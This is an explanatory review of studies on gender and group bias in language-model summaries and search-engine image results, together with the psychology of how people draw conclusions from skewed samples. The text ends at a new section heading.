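A summary about one person can also misrepresent a group. Researchers can test for this by changing the person's gender and checking whether the summary changes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) did this with social workers' records of the care needs of 617 older people from a London local authority. Rickman made a male and a female version of each record, identical except for gendered words such as "Mr" and "she", and left out records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models summarised both versions at six maximum lengths.

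Newer models were not necessarily fairer. Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, showed no significant gender differences on any measure, but Gemma, which Google released the same year, showed the most. BART and T5, two models from 2019, showed some.

Gemma's summaries of the male versions used about 5% more words for physical health problems and 8% more for mental health problems. Gemma more often described men as having a "complex" medical history, and 18 of the 19 uses of "disabled" referred to men. In one pair of summaries, the man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Women's summaries also tended to begin by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), and men's by describing the person ("Mr Smith has care needs").

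The models invented very little. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found 18 cases, across all the summaries, in which a model had added a diagnosis that wasn't in the record. Gemma's summaries of men and women differed mainly because it left out or softened details about women.

Gemma's summaries were more positive about women than about men by two automatic measures of tone. This could disadvantage women, because councils allocate care according to need. Someone who reads that a woman manages well "despite" her impairments may give her less help than a man with the same needs. The representational harm could then lead to an allocative one. Rickman didn't test whether care workers would make different decisions, and they would normally also assess people in person.

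One rare sentence could matter more than these averages. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but did not add this to the otherwise identical summary for a man. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. These counts are too small for the difference to be statistically significant, but a social worker reading that woman's summary could still be misled.

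The finding of no gender differences in Llama 3's summaries needs some caution. Rickman also used Llama 3 to correct the original records and change the gender in them, so the model was summarising text it had partly written, which may have made its task easier. The records were also at most 500 words long, while real case files can span decades. Still, a test on about 400 synthetic case notes gave similar results, with differences for Gemma and none for Llama 3. The choice of model therefore seems to matter, and a care provider could run the same test before choosing one.

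### Summaries without sources

Chatbots also answer questions such as "What do blind people think about immigration?" without looking anything up. With no comments to summarize, the model relies on patterns from its training. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) argues that these patterns misrepresent groups in two ways.

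The first problem is misportrayal. People who write on the web rarely say which social groups they belong to. A blind person writing about tax policy, for example, usually doesn't mention being blind. Text that mentions blind people may well have been written by sighted people, so a model that learns which words appear near "blind person" may learn what outsiders think of blind people.

Wang and colleagues tested this with four models from 2023, including GPT-4, and 3,200 participants. They asked the models to answer questions as a member of a given group, and compared the answers with those of real members and of outsiders imitating a member. For a question about what it is like to belong to the group, they applied six measures of similarity to each model, which gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations than to the members'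 answers in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so other people write much of the text that mentions it.

On political and similar questions, the pattern was again clear for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, but much weaker for White people. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person might imagine that blindness dominates a blind person's politics like this. The pattern did not appear in more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, where the person's identity made little difference to the answers.

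The second distortion is flattening, which means losing the differences within a group. Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with those of real group members and found that the models' answers varied less. They attribute this to training that rewards a model for predicting likely text, but that explanation seems incomplete. If 70% of women would give one answer and 30% another, a model gets the best training score by assigning the answers those same probabilities, which preserves the difference. The minority answer may disappear later, when the system favours the most likely words or when further training narrows the range of answers.

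Two changes to how people use the models reduced these problems but didn't remove them. Giving the model a name such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of the label "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of real group members, probably because names appear next to people's own writing more often than labels do. A setting that makes the model choose less likely words made its answers more varied.

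These experiments tested models that wrote as members of a group, while a summary describes the group from outside. The argument about misportrayal probably still applies when a model writes a summary without sources, since it would draw on the same text written by outsiders. The argument applies less when the model is given real comments from group members, though its training may still affect which comments it treats as typical.

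Flattening is a risk with or without sources, because any summary drops some differences. But a summary can also describe disagreement, which a single answer in one person's voice can't easily do. For example, "Blind people disagree about immigration, as sighted people do" is short and preserves the most important fact about the group's opinions. Wang and colleagues' results therefore don't show how often models would flatten a group when asked to describe it. The researchers also limit their claims to models trained in the usual way on web text, excluding models whose training data links each text to its author's identity.

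## What audits of search results and language models have found

Audits of search engines have mostly studied pictures of people at work, because labour statistics provide a baseline for each job. Most count the women and men in Google's image results. Google changes its results often, so each finding applies only to the time when the researchers collected the pictures.

### Women in pictures of occupations

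Kay and colleagues downloaded Google's top 100 images for each of 96 occupations over four days in July 2013. Three US crowd workers labelled the gender of the people in each picture. The researchers then dropped about half the occupations because their pictures were hard to use. Searches for "dishwasher" mostly returned machines, searches for "baker" returned people with the surname Baker, and many of the firefighters were dark silhouettes. The remaining 45 occupations did not differ detectably in gender or ethnic mix from the 535 in the US labour statistics.

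The researchers looked for two patterns. One was a general shortage of women. In an occupation where women hold half the jobs, their model predicts that women will make up about 45% of the people in the images, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 48%. (The odds ratio they report, 0.77, works out slightly lower, at 43.5%.)

The other pattern was stereotype exaggeration, for which the evidence was weak. A model that allowed for exaggeration fitted the data better than one that didn't, but the p-value was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If both patterns are real, they reinforce each other in male-dominated jobs and roughly cancel out in female-dominated ones. Consistent with this, the results for female-dominated jobs were close to the labour statistics.

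Kay and colleagues also studied how the pictures portrayed people, asking crowd workers to rate the top eight pictures of men and of women for each occupation on eight adjectives. Raters judged people of the majority gender in a job to be slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy than people of the other gender, and less inappropriate. The pictures themselves may have differed, as with the construction workers in skimpy costumes. Raters may also have found a male nurse less convincing simply because he was a man. The ratings can't separate these explanations.

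*Gender and Jobs in Online Image Searches* (Lam, Wojcik and colleagues, 2018), a Pew Research Center study, compared more than 10,000 Google images for 105 jobs, collected between July and September 2018, with labour statistics for 2017. Women were 40% of the people in the images and 46% of the workers. They were under-represented in the images for 57% of the jobs and over-represented for 42%, and for pharmacists the two shares matched. The shortfall averaged 33 percentage points in the ten jobs where it was largest and 12 points in the other 50 jobs where women were under-represented.

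In the Pew data, unlike the 2013 data, image results were less skewed by gender than the jobs themselves. In 38% of the jobs, at least 80% of the workers were of one gender, but only 21% of the image results were that skewed. Women were 2% of plumbers but 9% of the people in plumber images, and 6% of truck drivers but 15% of the people in truck driver images. Measurement error could account for some of this difference, because Pew labeled gender with software that was right for 88% of a sample of the search images. If the software mistook one man in ten for a woman, a page showing only male plumbers would appear to be 10% female. It is therefore still unclear whether Google's images exaggerated stereotypes in general, though the shortage of women in them is better established.

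Lam and colleagues also report that women appeared lower in the results, with the first man in position 2.0 on average and the first woman in position 3.7. This may be because the results included fewer women, rather than because of how Google ranks them. If 9 of 100 pictures show women and the order is random, the first woman will appear at about position 10 on average, and a few jobs with so few women are enough to raise the overall average.

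Pew's researchers ran a second analysis in 18 countries, using 307 translated job titles. Across the languages, the images of nurses and housekeepers showed mostly women, while those of chief executives, clergy and professors showed mostly men. The researchers didn't have comparable labour statistics for every country, so they couldn't tell whether the images under-represented women or men.

Danaë Metaxa and colleagues extended the comparison to race in *An Image of Society* (2021), using US workforce figures for 2020. For a job that is half women, they estimate that women make up 42% of the people in the images. For a job in which 22% of workers are people of colour (their share of the whole US workforce), the estimate is 16%. People of colour therefore had 73% of their expected share, a larger relative shortfall than for women, who had 84%. Comparing their gender results with those of Kay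 and colleagues, the researchers found little improvement.

The largest of these audits went beyond occupations. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google images for each of 3,495 social categories in August 2020, including roles such as "neighbour" and "friend". More than 6,000 people labelled the faces. Each category got a score from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), which converts to a share as follows:

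men's share = (1 + score) ÷ 2

For the 685 occupations that the researchers could match with US labour statistics for 2019, the average score was 0.15 in the images and 0.08 in the workforce, which means that men were 57.5% of the people in the images and 54% of the workers. With so many occupations, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 3.5 percentage points.

Guilbeault and colleagues describe male bias as more than four times stronger in Google's images than in a large collection of news articles, based on average scores of 0.14 and 0.03 across 2,986 categories. But the image score is based on the share of faces that are male, while the text score reflects how closely a word is associated with words for men or women, rescaled so that the most male category gets 1. A text score of 0.03 therefore doesn't mean that 51.5% of the people in the articles are men,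 and "four times" has no simple meaning. The researchers got similar results with other ways of rescaling, which makes it more believable that the bias is stronger in images.

The table compares the four audits of occupations. The figures from Kay et al. and Metaxa et al. are estimates for a job in which half the workers are women, and those from the other two audits are averages across real jobs.

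| Audit | Images collected | Occupations | Women in the jobs | Women in the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | July 2013 | 45 | 50% | about 45% |
| Lam and colleagues | July to September 2018 | 105 | 46% | 40% |
| Guilbeault and colleagues | August 2020 | 685 | 46% | 42.5% |
| *An Image of Society* | by 2021 | common occupations | 50% | 42% |

The gaps range from 3.5 to 8 points. The best-known example, the 16-point gap for chief executives in 2013, was much larger than usual.

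### Searches for "person"

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for the word "person" because about half of all people are women in nearly every country, whereas an occupation may have few women in it. The word "person" also translates well. Spanish, for example, has different words for a male and a female doctor, but "la persona" can refer to anyone. The researchers translated the word into each country's main language, used a service that made their computer appear to be in that country, and had an assistant count the women and men in the first 100 images.

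The study covered 58 countries in at least one of two rounds. The connection worked in 37 countries in August 2021 and in 52 in November. A summary from the Institute for Public Relations gives the number as 153, but that is how many countries the researchers tried to reach.

Men's share of the images was higher in countries with more gender inequality, as measured by a World Economic Forum index that covers work, education, health and politics. Men were about 90% of the people in the results for Hungary and Turkey, half in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium. The correlation was about 0.5 in both rounds, so inequality accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation between countries.

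Vlasceanu and Amodio conclude that the search results reflect inequality in society. This is plausible, but a correlation doesn't show how it happens, and more equal countries may also differ in wealth, language, or the number of local websites that supply pictures. The figures for individual countries were also not very stable. Among the countries the researchers could measure twice, the correlation between the August and November results was 0.60, so a country's rank could change a lot within three months.

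### Women who look younger than men

Guilbeault and colleagues' 2025 study of age used 657,035 Google images for the same 3,495 categories, along with other pictures and videos. The age gap between women and men is easiest to grasp for celebrities, whose birth dates are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film database IMDb, 5.4 years younger in a set from Google Images, and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. However, celebrities are not typical, and the entertainment industry may simply prefer younger women.

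The census, which is the better comparison, shows no such age gap overall. Across industries, the correlation between the images and the census was only 0.13, so the age gap in the pictures is a poor guide to the real gap in an industry.

The age gap is only very weakly correlated with an occupation's perceived status (0.08), its median earnings (0.11) and its gender pay gap (0.04), although the paper's summary says the age gap is starkest for occupations with higher status and earnings. There may well be a link with status, but a correlation of 0.11 means that earnings account for only about 1% of the variation in the age gap. The earnings figures also cover several years, so the same occupation is counted more than once, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

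Text seems to contain a similar association. In GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, categories closer to words for men also tended to be closer to words for old age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other models showed comparable patterns. These tests measure how a model represents words internally, and the associations won't necessarily appear in its answers.

### ChatGPT's résumés

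Guilbeault and colleagues tested actual answers in June 2024. They asked ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for 54 occupations. The applicants had 16 female and 16 male names, which the researchers had matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age that people associate with them. With 20 résumés for each combination,

54 occupations × 32 names × 20 = 34,560 résumés

A man and a woman applying for the same job should on average get similar résumés, but ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, had them graduate 1.3 years more recently, and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When the researchers left out the names and let ChatGPT choose the applicant's name and gender, it again made the men older, by 1.3 years.

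The researchers then had ChatGPT score nearly 40,000 résumés, including some without names, from 1 to 100. Older applicants tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.27. Each additional year of age added about 0.04 points more to men's scores than to women's, or 1.2 points over 30 years. Older men got the highest scores, but young women scored higher than young men. An employer who reads every résumé can ignore a difference of about one point. But if software passes on only the top scorers and many applicants have similar scores, one point could decide who gets an interview, in which case the stereotype would lead to an allocative harm.

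Unlike the writing test, the scoring test is weakened by differences in the contents of the résumés, which ChatGPT had written itself. Older men may have scored well because their résumés described better careers, rather than because ChatGPT preferred older men. Rickman's test on care records avoided this problem by changing only the person's gender. A similar test here would give the same résumé a male name and then a female one.

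### Do people search for occupations?

In audits of how search engines portray occupations, researchers choose the queries. *Perceptions in Pixels* (Gleason, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) instead used queries that people had typed. Between August and December 2020, consenting US residents installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The researchers obtained 54,070 different image queries from 643 people.

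The researchers wanted queries that would bring up people without specifying who, so they removed searches for named people, such as Taylor Swift, and searches that mentioned a gender or ethnic group. They also removed queries that returned sexual results or few pictures of people. This left 1,481 queries, about 3% of the original set. More than 30% of these were about fashion (such as "tuxedo"), and art, children and sports each accounted for 5% to 10%. Occupations were not among the leading categories, though a search for "nurse" might have been counted under medicine.

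The occupation queries that researchers choose are therefore a poor sample of what people look for. They may still matter, because even a small share of Google's searches is a large number, and someone looking up a job may be more interested in who does it than someone shopping for a tuxedo.

In August 2022, Gleason and colleagues ran the queries on Google and Bing and had crowd workers label the people in the top 15 results for a sample of 220 queries. Women and men appeared about equally often on both search engines, so the shortage of women in pictures of jobs doesn't seem to extend to everyday searches as a whole. The estimates for single categories are very uncertain, though. In sports, for example, women's share could have been anywhere from 19% to 48%.

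Age and skin tone were more lopsided. More than 80% of the people appeared to be 40 or younger, and the average age was below the US median of 38.9 in 11 of 15 categories. The second lightest of ten skin tones was the most common, and about two thirds of the people had one of the three lightest.

Users mostly saw light-skinned people, but it is hard to say how far these results under-represent people with darker skin. No population figures exist for this scale, so the researchers used its midpoint as the baseline. In a country where most people have light skin, even pictures that matched the population would fall on the light side of the midpoint.

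The filters also removed the kind of page that worried Noble. They would have excluded her query "black girls" both because it names a group and because it returned pornography. Black participants were about nine percentage points more likely than others to include the word "Black" in a query about people. Gleason and colleagues suggest that some users may have to add such words to find results that represent them.

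### Small changes of wording

A company can respond to an audit by correcting only the query that attracted attention. Feng and Shah (2022) tested for this in *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?* by searching for ten occupations from the 2013 audit, each with and without the words "United States". They collected more than 18,000 images from Google, Baidu (China), Naver (South Korea) and Yandex (Russia).

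By then, the share of women in the results for "CEO" matched their current share of the job, according to the University of Washington, but adding "United States" to the search brought up fewer women. In the screenshots that Feng and Shah reproduce from Google and Bing, "CEO United States" shows almost only men and "CEO UK" shows no women. Even "CEO" and "chief executive officer" returned noticeably different shares of women. Across the occupations, adding the country changed women's share most clearly in the first 50 images, the ones people are most likely to see.

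Feng and Shah conclude that search engines had corrected particular queries without dealing with the underlying problem. The Pew audit offers some support for this, as it found that women were still only 10% of the people in Google's results for "chief executive" in 2018, three years after Kay and colleagues published their findings. Either the correction came later or it didn't cover that wording.

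However, adding a country may also change what the query means. "CEO" may bring up stock photos of models in suits, while "CEO United States" may bring up the heads of large American companies. Women ran 4.8% of the 500 largest in 2018, according to Pew, so a page of their CEOs with almost no women would be fairly accurate. Outsiders can't check this explanation because search companies don't publish what they changed.

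This explanation doesn't account for what happened when researchers added the word "intelligent" to a search. *Representativeness and face-ism* (Ulloa, Richter and colleagues, 2022) used 240 automated browsers in Ohio, California and London to search Google, Bing, Baidu and Yandex in March 2021. Women were about half of the people in Google's results for "person", but only about 30% for "intelligent person", which is too low by any plausible baseline.

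Google's images also showed more of women's bodies than of men's, especially for the query "intelligent person". The researchers divided the height of each person's face by the height of the visible body, because earlier studies had found that people rate someone as more intelligent when the face fills more of the picture. This figure was 6 percentage points lower for women than for men in the results for "person", and 20 points lower in the results for "intelligent person".

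But other search engines didn't all follow this pattern. On Baidu, women outnumbered men in the results for "person". On Yandex, men far outnumbered women for both queries, but adding "intelligent" slightly raised women's share. Ulloa and colleagues therefore warn against general claims about bias in search engines.

### A recent audit, and groups other than women

For *Invisible in Search?*, Makhortykh, Rohrbach and Sydorova (2025) searched Google Images for "Holocaust victim" and "Holocaust victims" from 35 countries, in the local languages, and collected 4,381 results from the top 50 for each search. About 40% of the people in the images were women, and about 14% appeared to be under 18. Women were in the majority only among the youngest people. The researchers had expected both women and children to outnumber adult men, because photographs and memorials have often emphasised them.

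The researchers did not compare these figures with the actual share of women or children among the victims, so the audit can't show whether Google under-represented either group. They also didn't check who was in each picture, and some of the men may have been guards, or politicians at a commemoration. The study is more informative about differences between countries. Every picture in the Hebrew results from Israel included people, compared with fewer than 60% in Sweden and Croatia. The researchers found no link between women's share and a country's gender equality, so the pattern Vlasceanu and Amodio found for "person" may not hold for other queries.

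Other recent work, such as Samuel and colleagues' comparison of rerankers, has tested parts of a search system in isolation, so it doesn't show what users of a commercial search engine would see.

Most of the figures in these audits are now out of date. The four audits of occupations used pictures from 2021 or earlier, and the "CEO" results had already changed by the time Feng and Shah checked them. Newer models have since replaced the one used in the ChatGPT test, and Rickman's results suggest that bias can differ greatly between models of the same age. The general shortage of women in pictures of jobs is more likely to have lasted, since it appeared in all four audits over seven years. Counting faces in image results doesn't show how a written answer describes a group.

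Much less is known about groups other than women. Of the four audits of occupations, only *An Image of Society* reports shares by race, and its main figure combines all people of colour. A shortage of Black people could therefore go unnoticed if there were more Asian people than expected. Gleason and colleagues cite two audits of six search engines that looked at race. In one, searches about migrants over-represented non-White people and under-represented women. In the other, pictures of artificial intelligence mostly looked White. A larger share of the pictures is not always better for a group, since over-representing non-White people among migrants can reinforce a stereotype.

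None of the audits described here counted disabled or gay people. Photographs often don't show whether someone belongs to either group, so an auditor would also have to examine captions and text.

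## How people draw conclusions about a group from a skewed sample

An audit can show that one in ten image results for a profession is a picture of a woman. The conclusions readers draw from those pictures depend on what they already believed and how they think the search engine chose the pictures.

Suppose a reader believes that 30% of the people in a profession are women, and is as confident as someone who has met 50 randomly chosen members, 15 of them women. An image search then shows ten people, including one woman. If the reader treats the pictures as a random sample of the profession, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in response to evidence, amounts to adding the new people to the old ones:

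(15 + 1) ÷ (50 + 10) = 16 ÷ 60 = 26.7%

The estimate falls by only about three points because ten people are few compared with 50.

A reader who already estimates that women hold 30% of the jobs should keep that estimate if they know that the selection has nothing to do with frequency. For example, if a designer decided in advance to show nine men and one woman, the page would look the same whether women held 10% of the jobs or 50%, so it can't help the reader decide between those figures.

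Most real searches are somewhere in between. In the 2013 results for "CEO", women's share of the pictures was about 0.4 times their share of actual CEOs. A reader who knew that an engine always cut women's share by this much, and who estimated the true share at 30%, would expect 12% of the people pictured to be women. Seeing one woman in ten pictures is close to that, so the reader's estimate should fall only to 29.7%.

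Readers therefore make an error when they give search results more weight than the selection process justifies. Someone who knows about the skew and still moves to 26.7% makes this error, while someone with no reason to suspect the engine has reasoned well from a false assumption, although they may end up further from the truth. Counting the same evidence repeatedly is also an error. If a reader sees the same page ten times and treats it as 100 new people, their estimate falls to 25 ÷ 150, or 16.7%.

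### Failing to correct for the selection

In *Beware of samples!*, Fiedler (2000) argues that people often fail to allow for how they got their evidence. People can't directly observe how common something is in a whole population, so they rely on samples from the world or from memory. These samples tend to over-represent whatever is nearby, striking or already the focus of attention, and Fiedler holds that people lack the ability to correct for this. In *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making*, Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell point out that a judgement can therefore be biased even when memory and reasoning are sound, because the sample itself may be biased.

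A search query can produce a skewed sample. Suppose 1% of the migrants in a region have committed fraud, and someone searches for "migrant fraud" and reads ten accurate news stories about migrants who did. The search picked out these migrants because they committed fraud, so the reader can't learn from the stories how many other migrants are honest. Few readers would conclude that all migrants commit fraud, but someone who raises their estimate from 1% to 5% because of the stories makes a smaller version of the same mistake.

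*Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that partly tests whether people can correct for selection if they know about it. Participants used a mock search engine with 30 results about two candidates for UK prime minister, which ranked the results favouring one candidate first. After searching, 39.0% more people supported that candidate than before. The increase was 22.1% with a banner warning that the ranking was biased, and 13.8% when labels also showed which candidate each result favoured.

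People moved towards the favoured candidate even when the page included a warning about the bias. The warnings also led them to open more of the lower-ranked results. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from reading a less skewed sample rather than from correcting for the skew.

### Judging frequency by what comes to mind

Readers rarely count the people they see in search results. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works because common things tend to be easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

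In one of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments, people listened to a list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 less famous men, while others had 19 very famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people who judged whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the group with the more famous names. Other participants tried to recall the names and remembered an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 less famous ones.

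The bias also appeared when Tversky and Kahneman asked whether certain letters, such as K, occur more often as the first or third letter of a word. Most people chose first, and words are easier to think of by their first letter, but all five letters tested are more common in third place. Variations of the experiment gave the same result, and paying people for accuracy didn't help. But the researchers had picked those five letters because they expected memory to mislead people about them, so the experiment doesn't show how often people misjudge frequency in general.

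In the experiment with names, different people did the recalling and the judging, so the results can't show that those who recalled more famous women were the ones who overestimated the number of women. People may also have judged by how many names they could recall, rather than by how easily the names came to mind.

Under either explanation, a few memorable pictures in search results can affect beliefs more than the overall proportions do. They can even counteract the skew, because a reader who sees nine unknown male astronauts and one famous woman may later remember only the woman and overestimate how many astronauts are women.

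### Small groups and rare behaviour

Under-representation could make a group look worse even if the results portray its members as favourably as members of other groups. The evidence for this comes from research on illusory correlation, the tendency to see a link between two things that isn't in the data.

David Hamilton and Robert Gifford demonstrated the effect in 1976, in an experiment that Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues (2009) describe in *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation*. Participants read about the behaviour of people in two groups, called A and B:

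| Group | Positive behaviours | Negative behaviours | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| B | 9 | 4 | 69% |

The groups behaved equally well, but participants rated group A more favourably than group B. In experiments of this kind, people also often overestimate how many of the negative behaviours came from group B. When most of the behaviours are negative, people instead rate group B, the smaller group, more favourably.

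Hamilton and Gifford argued that rare things attract attention. Members of group B and negative behaviours were both rare, so a member of group B behaving badly stood out. Other psychologists think that good behaviour by group A is the easiest to remember because it is the most common. Fiedler argues that people remember the proportions imperfectly, and their estimates drift towards an even split between good and bad. This affects group B more because people have seen fewer examples of its behaviour.

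Some researchers doubt that the participants were making a mistake at all. In *The rationality of illusory correlation*, Costello and Watts (2019) use the rule of succession, which estimates a proportion after adding one imaginary case of each kind. The rule suits someone who starts with no idea of the proportion. The estimated shares of positive behaviour are then

- group A: (18 + 1) ÷ (26 + 2) = 67.9%
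- group B: (9 + 1) ÷ (13 + 2) = 66.7%

So a sensible person would expect slightly better behaviour from group A, because there is more evidence that its members mostly behave well. The gap is only about one point when people remember everything, though it would grow if they forgot some of the behaviours. The difference in evidence can justify a small preference for group A, but it doesn't justify misremembering who did what.

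The effect has replicated well. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) cite several earlier publications in support of it, including a 1990 paper by Mullen and Johnson. In *The moral foundations of illusory correlation* (2017), participants again rated the smaller group less favourably and attributed a higher percentage of negative behaviours to it. The effects were fairly small, with r = 0.22 and r = 0.26. It is less clear whether the effect lasts as people see more examples. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (2019) cites one study in which it disappeared and another in which it persisted.

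If rare and striking cases cause the problem, search engines should be able to reduce it by showing fewer of them. If the cause is too little information about the smaller group, showing more members of that group should help. Sherman and colleagues note that each explanation has some support, so both changes might help.

Language models may make a similar error. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models linked the more frequent of two groups with positive behaviour. A model that summarises many documents about a majority and a few about a minority could therefore introduce a difference between the groups that isn't in the documents.

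### Building a picture of the typical member

People also use examples to form a prototype, a mental picture of a typical member of a category. Their prototype of a small group may exaggerate the traits that set it apart from a larger one.

Sherman and colleagues base this idea on a 1988 experiment by Medin and Edelson. Participants learned to diagnose two invented diseases, one of which appeared three times as often as the other. For example, the common disease might always cause a rash and a headache, and the rare one a rash and a stomachache. Participants then diagnosed a patient with a headache and a stomachache. These symptoms pointed equally strongly to the two diseases, so the common disease was the better guess, but people tended to choose the rare one.

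Sherman and colleagues think people learn about the common category first and take in all its features. When they later learn about the rare category, they focus on the feature that distinguishes it and come to link the two strongly. Other researchers have found the same effect in many settings, and Sherman and colleagues report five experiments on social groups that support their explanation.

If the first pictures of engineers that a reader sees show men in hard hats, and a few later ones show women in hard hats smiling at the camera, the reader may come to associate female engineers with smiling. The reader may hardly notice that the women wear hard hats too.

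People may store traces of individual examples, rather than a single average picture, and combine them when they make a judgement. Smith used this model to explain illusory correlation. Under this model, one unusual picture might have little effect on the reader's general idea of an engineer but still come to mind when someone asks about female engineers.

### Common, typical and proper

A trait can seem typical of a group without being common in it. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) describes a measure by the economist Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, who call a trait representative of a group if it is more frequent there than in a comparison group:

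representativeness = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of the comparison group with the trait

Suppose 5% of the people in a coastal region fish for a living, compared with 0.5% elsewhere, and 40% of people in both places work in offices. The ratio of the region's share to the share elsewhere is 10 for fishing and 1 for office work. People may therefore think of someone from the region as a fisher, although 95% of its inhabitants don't fish for a living.

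Beliefs about which jobs are proper for a group are separate from estimates of how many of its members do those jobs and from the mental images people have of them. A reader might know that 30% of surgeons are women, picture a man when someone mentions a surgeon, and think that surgery is a suitable job for women. Skewed search results could affect one of these and not the others.

- **How common something is.** Readers can correct this belief if they know how the engine selected the results, or look up the workforce figures.
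- **What is typical.** This is harder to correct, because the pictures may still come to mind first when the reader knows that they are unrepresentative.
- **What is proper.** No number of pictures of male surgeons is evidence that women shouldn't be surgeons. But a girl who sees only men may infer that other people don't expect her to become one.

A change to the results can also improve one belief while making another less accurate. If five of the ten pictures showed women, the reader who started at 30% and treated the pictures as a random sample would raise their estimate to 20 ÷ 60, or 33.3%. That would be slightly too high if 30% was correct, but the reader might become more willing to see surgery as a job for women. A study that measured only percentage estimates would miss this benefit.

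### Order as evidence of merit

People click more often on results near the top of a search page, and they may also read a high position as a sign of quality. The best-known evidence comes from *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015), which reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. The experiments concerned political candidates, not social groups.

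In the largest US experiment, 2,100 people used a mock search engine to read about Tony Abbott and Julia Gillard, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Few participants knew much about either. Everyone could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. For two thirds of the participants, the ranking favoured one of the candidates. Before searching, 701 of these 1,400 people preferred the candidate whom their ranking would favour, and afterwards 961 did:

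(961 − 701) ÷ 701 = 37.1%

This figure is the increase in the number of supporters, the measure the researchers use. Among all 1,400 people, support rose by about 19 percentage points, from 50% to 69%. Another experiment took place during India's 2014 election, among 2,150 voters who knew the candidates well. The favoured candidates gained 10.6% more supporters, which raised their support by 3.6 percentage points.

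In *America's Digital Shield* (2023), his testimony to the US Senate, Epstein attributes the effect of biased rankings to a learned habit. Most searches are for simple facts, and the right answer is usually at the top, so people learn to expect that higher results are better and truer. When researchers weakened this habit in an experiment by putting the answers to simple questions in random positions, biased rankings had less effect on people's political views. If the habit carries over to social groups, someone who searches for "great scientists" and sees men at the top might conclude that men are better scientists, even if women appear further down.

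Epstein's team has found similar effects on other topics. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) report increases of 25.0% for opinions on artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for whether people are born gay. The last topic concerns a social group, but not how common gay people are or what they are like.

A high position may instead influence people only by determining what they read. Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Is Not What We Ordered* by giving 364 people ten search results about a debated topic such as obesity, with equal numbers for and against a claim. People changed their views by about the same amount however the results were ordered. The researchers calculated that the data were 8.56 times as likely if order had no influence as if it had some.

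That test is weaker than it looks because it measured how far people's views moved but not in which direction, so someone who moved against the ranking counted the same as someone who moved with it. When the researchers looked at direction in the most biased rankings, people whose top results supported the claim had become more favourable to it, and people whose top results opposed it had become slightly less favourable.

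Even so, this probably happened because people opened different pages. Among the 77 people who read equal numbers of pages for and against, the order made no detectable difference. In the whole sample, people tended to move towards the side they had read more about (correlation 0.34). Rankings can clearly change opinions about unfamiliar subjects, but it is less certain that people treat rank itself as evidence of merit.

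### What limits these effects

Prior knowledge should make people harder to mislead. If the reader's prior estimate of 30% carried as much weight as 500 observations, the page with one woman in ten would lower it only to 29.6%, but if it carried as much weight as ten, it would fall to 20%. Epstein and Robertson's US experiment fits this pattern: the increase was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who knew them better. In India, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

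People who strongly associate two things can overestimate how often they have seen them together. Tversky and Kahneman describe experiments by Loren Chapman, who showed people every possible pairing of certain words equally often. Participants still thought they had seen "bacon" with "eggs" more often than with "tiger". A reader with a firm stereotype might likewise remember a balanced page of search results as confirming it.

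Noticing the bias doesn't reliably protect people from it. In the US experiment, the 120 people who noticed it without a warning moved towards the favoured candidate at least as much as the others. Explicit warnings worked better, but in the 2017 study only alternating the results for the two candidates eliminated the effect.

Contact with real members of a group should help, as other knowledge does, because it provides evidence from outside the search engine. Someone who has worked with 200 people in the profession, 60 of them women, would lower their estimate of the share of women only from 30% to 29.0% after seeing the page. They could also think of real women they know instead of the pictures. None of these experiments tested contact directly, though, and colleagues are a selected sample too. A person whose firm hires few women may already have too low an estimate before seeing the search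 page.

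## Experiments on beliefs and choices

Experiments on how search results affect beliefs about social groups have mostly dealt with women and men at work. Researchers typically show participants pictures of people in an occupation, vary how many of the pictures show women, and then ask who does the job, whom they would hire or how the pictures made them feel. The effects range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 25 points, partly because the questions differ so much.

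### Picking a picture for a job

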